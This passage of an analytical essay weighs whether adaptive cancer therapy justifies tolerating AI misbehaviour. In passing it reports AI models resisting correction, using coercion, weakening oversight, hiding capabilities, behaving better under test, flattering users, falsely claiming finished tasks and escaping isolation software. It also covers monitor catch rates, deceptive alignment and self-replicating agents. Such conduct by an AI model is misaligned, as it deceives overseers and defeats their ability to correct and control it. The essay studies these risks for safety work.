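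Such events favour the selfish side over time. In a population of N agents, the chance that a single enforcer takes over a selfish population is (1 − s)^(N − 1) times the chance of the reverse. With 10 agents and s = 0.5, the ratio is 1 in 512. Chassang therefore designed "pragmatic" enforcers, which share and refuse trades only when they are in a large enough majority. In simulations with language models making the decisions, humans received 33% of the beer from populations that started with pragmatic enforcers, compared with 22% and 27% for two simpler kinds. The share still declined over time.

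In this model, well-behaved agents hold back badly behaved ones, whereas tumour containment relies on treatable cancer cells to hold back untreatable ones. The model supports filling a population with good agents that refuse to cooperate with bad ones, but gives no reason to leave mild offenders in place. It also assumes that agents can see each other's principles before trading, which Chassang acknowledges may be hard to arrange.

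The argument for tolerating open cheating in training is also weaker because good conduct can replace the cheating. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a mathematical model from the AI research group EleutherAI, distinguishes corrections that destroy work, such as a filter that blocks an output, from those that redirect it, such as retraining. Retraining ideally leaves an equally capable model that does the same work without the fault. A drug that kills a sensitive cell leaves room for a resistant one, but successful retraining fills that room with honest work. The exception is a task on which no honest answer scores well, and the developer can usually change that task or its grader.

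Containment also requires that some of the dangerous variant already exists. According to Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, studies have not shown that deployed frontier models have lasting objectives incompatible with human safety or control. In staged tests, models have hidden their capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion. These results are a good reason to look for hidden misbehaviour, but they are too little evidence to justify tolerating visible misbehaviour in order to suppress the hidden kind.

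### Does hiding cost the system anything?

In the Moffitt model, resistant cells decline during a pause in treatment because they compete poorly without the drug. The closest argument about AI concerns a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that a model whose goals had become slightly longer-term, but not enough to make such deception worthwhile, would earn less immediate reward, so training should remove those goals before they became dangerous.

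If Wheaton is right, the disadvantage arises during training, whereas the disadvantage of resistance in a tumour matters most when treatment stops. During a treatment pause, cells keep dividing, and the fitter type makes up a growing share of the tumour. When developers stop training a model, its weights no longer change, so a hidden fault stays the same. If other training continues, it may change the fault, but stopping the corrective training does not by itself shrink it.

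Hidden faults can apparently also persist without much effect on a model's performance. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), which draws on immunology and cybersecurity, describes studies in which further training temporarily bypassed misbehaviour without fully correcting it, and in which harmful abilities were easy to bring back. Some resistant cancer cells must spend energy running pumps, but an unused ability stored in a model's weights need not slow the model down or lower its score.

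EleutherAI's model gives a rough idea of how large a disadvantage uncooperative AI would need for containment to work. It divides the AI work used to build new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one, each of which shapes the next generation. The uncooperative share starts at 5% and, on the central estimates, settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. With the other estimates unchanged, the share would stay below 10% if uncooperative work reproduced itself less than 70% as effectively as cooperative work. EleutherAI sees no strong reason to expect a disadvantage that large, and its central estimate is no disadvantage.

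Either monitoring about three times as much or correcting known faults six times as fast would also keep the uncooperative share below 10%. These estimates rest on weak evidence, and the model treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it could pass itself on, which is not yet true according to the paper. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The result is more useful for choosing which quantities to measure than for predicting what will happen.

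### Is there a marker the system cannot influence?

PSA is an imperfect marker whose errors can be large and last for months, but cancer cells do not change how much PSA they make because a blood test is due. An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, as OpenAI's and Apollo's results suggest. Errors in AI tests may also grow with the problem the tests are meant to measure, because a more capable and deceptive system may be better at passing them.

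EleutherAI researchers put the observed rate of misbehaviour in recent models at 1% to 5%. In experiments, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of agents' hidden side tasks, depending on what they could see, and the researchers assume that about half of today's misbehaviour is caught. An observed rate of 2.5% then implies a true rate of 5%. If the true rate doubled to 10% and monitors caught only a quarter of it, the observed rate would still be 2.5%. A doctor using a marker that stayed flat while the tumour grew would not know when to restart the drug.

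In the model's simulations, the observed rate of misbehaviour carries some information about the outcome. The uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures. That figure was 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI began to contribute as much as people to building AI, and 29% among those where it was higher. But a clean record "never certifies safety", because for every simulated good outcome there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely.

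Developers can improve the marker by retesting old models with new methods. EleutherAI researchers compared scores that Anthropic published over several releases and found that newer audits tended to find more misbehaviour in the same models. If repeated audits stopped finding more, that would suggest they had found most of it. But these results come too late to guide a monitor that must decide within minutes. In the Moffitt trial, PSA took weeks or months to double during a pause, which left time for monthly tests, whereas OpenAI's long-running model needed only an hour to find a way out of its isolation software.

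### Can anyone live with the harm?

A man with few symptoms can often live for years with a tumour of stable size, and many AI faults are similarly tolerable. A model that flatters its user or falsely claims to have finished a task causes small, frequent harms that people can notice and correct, and that developers can learn from. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects progress to be too smooth for one new model to gain a decisive advantage. According to the same article, others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, still fear there will not be enough time to learn by trial and error.

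Some failures cannot be reversed even now. OpenAI could close its model's unauthorised GitHub submission, but could not take back the method it had revealed. Rare failures also matter when a system is widely used. If people use a system 100 million times a day and one use in a billion causes serious harm, such harm will occur about every ten days. A test of 10,000 cases would probably miss a fault this rare, yet its rate could still be unacceptable.

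Tolerance should therefore depend more on how bad the worst plausible event is, and whether anyone could stop it in time, than on how often the fault occurs. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* applies similar reasoning to systems that care about reward or about being selected. Early versions are easier to defend against than systems that scheme towards a shared long-term goal, partly because separate copies have different goals. Far more capable versions would pose an enormous risk, so developers must eventually learn to avoid building them. Any tolerance of fitness-seeking systems would therefore have to be temporary, whereas containment of a tumour is meant to last as long as possible.

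### Options a patient does not have

Containment suits metastatic prostate cancer because no available treatment cures it and the patient's body cannot be replaced. AI developers, by contrast, can return to an earlier version, retrain from a point before the fault appeared, restrict access or not release the model at all. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor less than two months later. Chen and colleagues' automated agents made improvements on all ten faults they worked on.

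These options have limits. The earlier version has faults of its own, rival companies may release their models anyway, and nobody can recall published weights. Cadotte describes the situation most like metastatic disease, in which someone deliberately releases self-replicating agents that spread across computers beyond their developer's reach. Those agents would be a population that nobody could withdraw, and they might compete for computing power.

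Even then, leaving the weaker agents alive probably would not hold back the stronger ones. Competition suppresses growth only when resources are scarce. Alectinib given with pauses failed in mice with lung cancer partly because the tumours showed little sign of crowding before they became lethal. Self-replicating agents would probably have to take over much of the computing power they could reach before they crowded each other out, and by then they would have done enormous damage.

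### Tolerance that needs no tumour

Developers can justify tolerating some misbehaviour without any theory of competition. Engineers do not guarantee that an aircraft or a nuclear plant will never fail. *Embedding safety in ML development* recommends the same kind of risk management for AI, though it concedes that the field had very good reasons for not widely adopting it. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* ranks detecting misbehaviour above preventing it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which predicts that competition will favour selfish systems, recommends several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses.

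One way to tell the two kinds of tolerance apart is to ask whether the developer would remove the fault if removal were free and complete. A developer practising risk management would, because the fault does only harm and is accepted to avoid the cost or delay of fixing it, whereas a developer practising containment would keep the fault because it is useful. OpenAI was practising risk management when it restored limited access to its long-running model, since it would presumably have been glad to remove the low-severity actions that its new safeguards missed. Anthropic's recommendation of inoculation prompting for cheating that it fails to prevent is also risk management.

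Pausing and restarting a model is less like adaptive therapy than it looks. A doctor pauses the drug and lets the tumour grow, while OpenAI paused its long-running model and strengthened the safeguards. The only real similarity is that the doctor and OpenAI both respond to what they observe instead of following a fixed schedule, which is good practice in any field with a reliable measurement.

### How much could a clinical result add?

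Even if AI systems resembled tumours much more closely, with competing variants, a disadvantage to hiding and a trustworthy marker, adaptive therapy would still be a weak precedent. Its best-known human result comes from a small, non-randomised comparison, and SWOG 9346, which paused treatment later than adaptive therapy does, showed no survival gain.

A success in prostate cancer would also be hard to transfer. The benefit depends on how strongly particular cells compete and how crowded the tumour is, and these differ enough between cancers that a schedule designed for one could shorten lives in another. Oncologists would want a new trial before using the abiraterone schedule in lung cancer, and AI developers have even less reason to rely on it. If adaptive therapy had an even chance of working in prostate cancer, and a success had a one in five chance of carrying over to AI, this line of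 argument would deserve a weight of one in ten. Both estimates are illustrative, and one in five looks generous because most of the conditions have no clear counterpart in AI.

If ANZadapt finds that pausing abiraterone brings no benefit, that would be equally weak evidence against risk management. OpenAI would have no more reason than before to withdraw a model whose small faults its monitors reliably catch.
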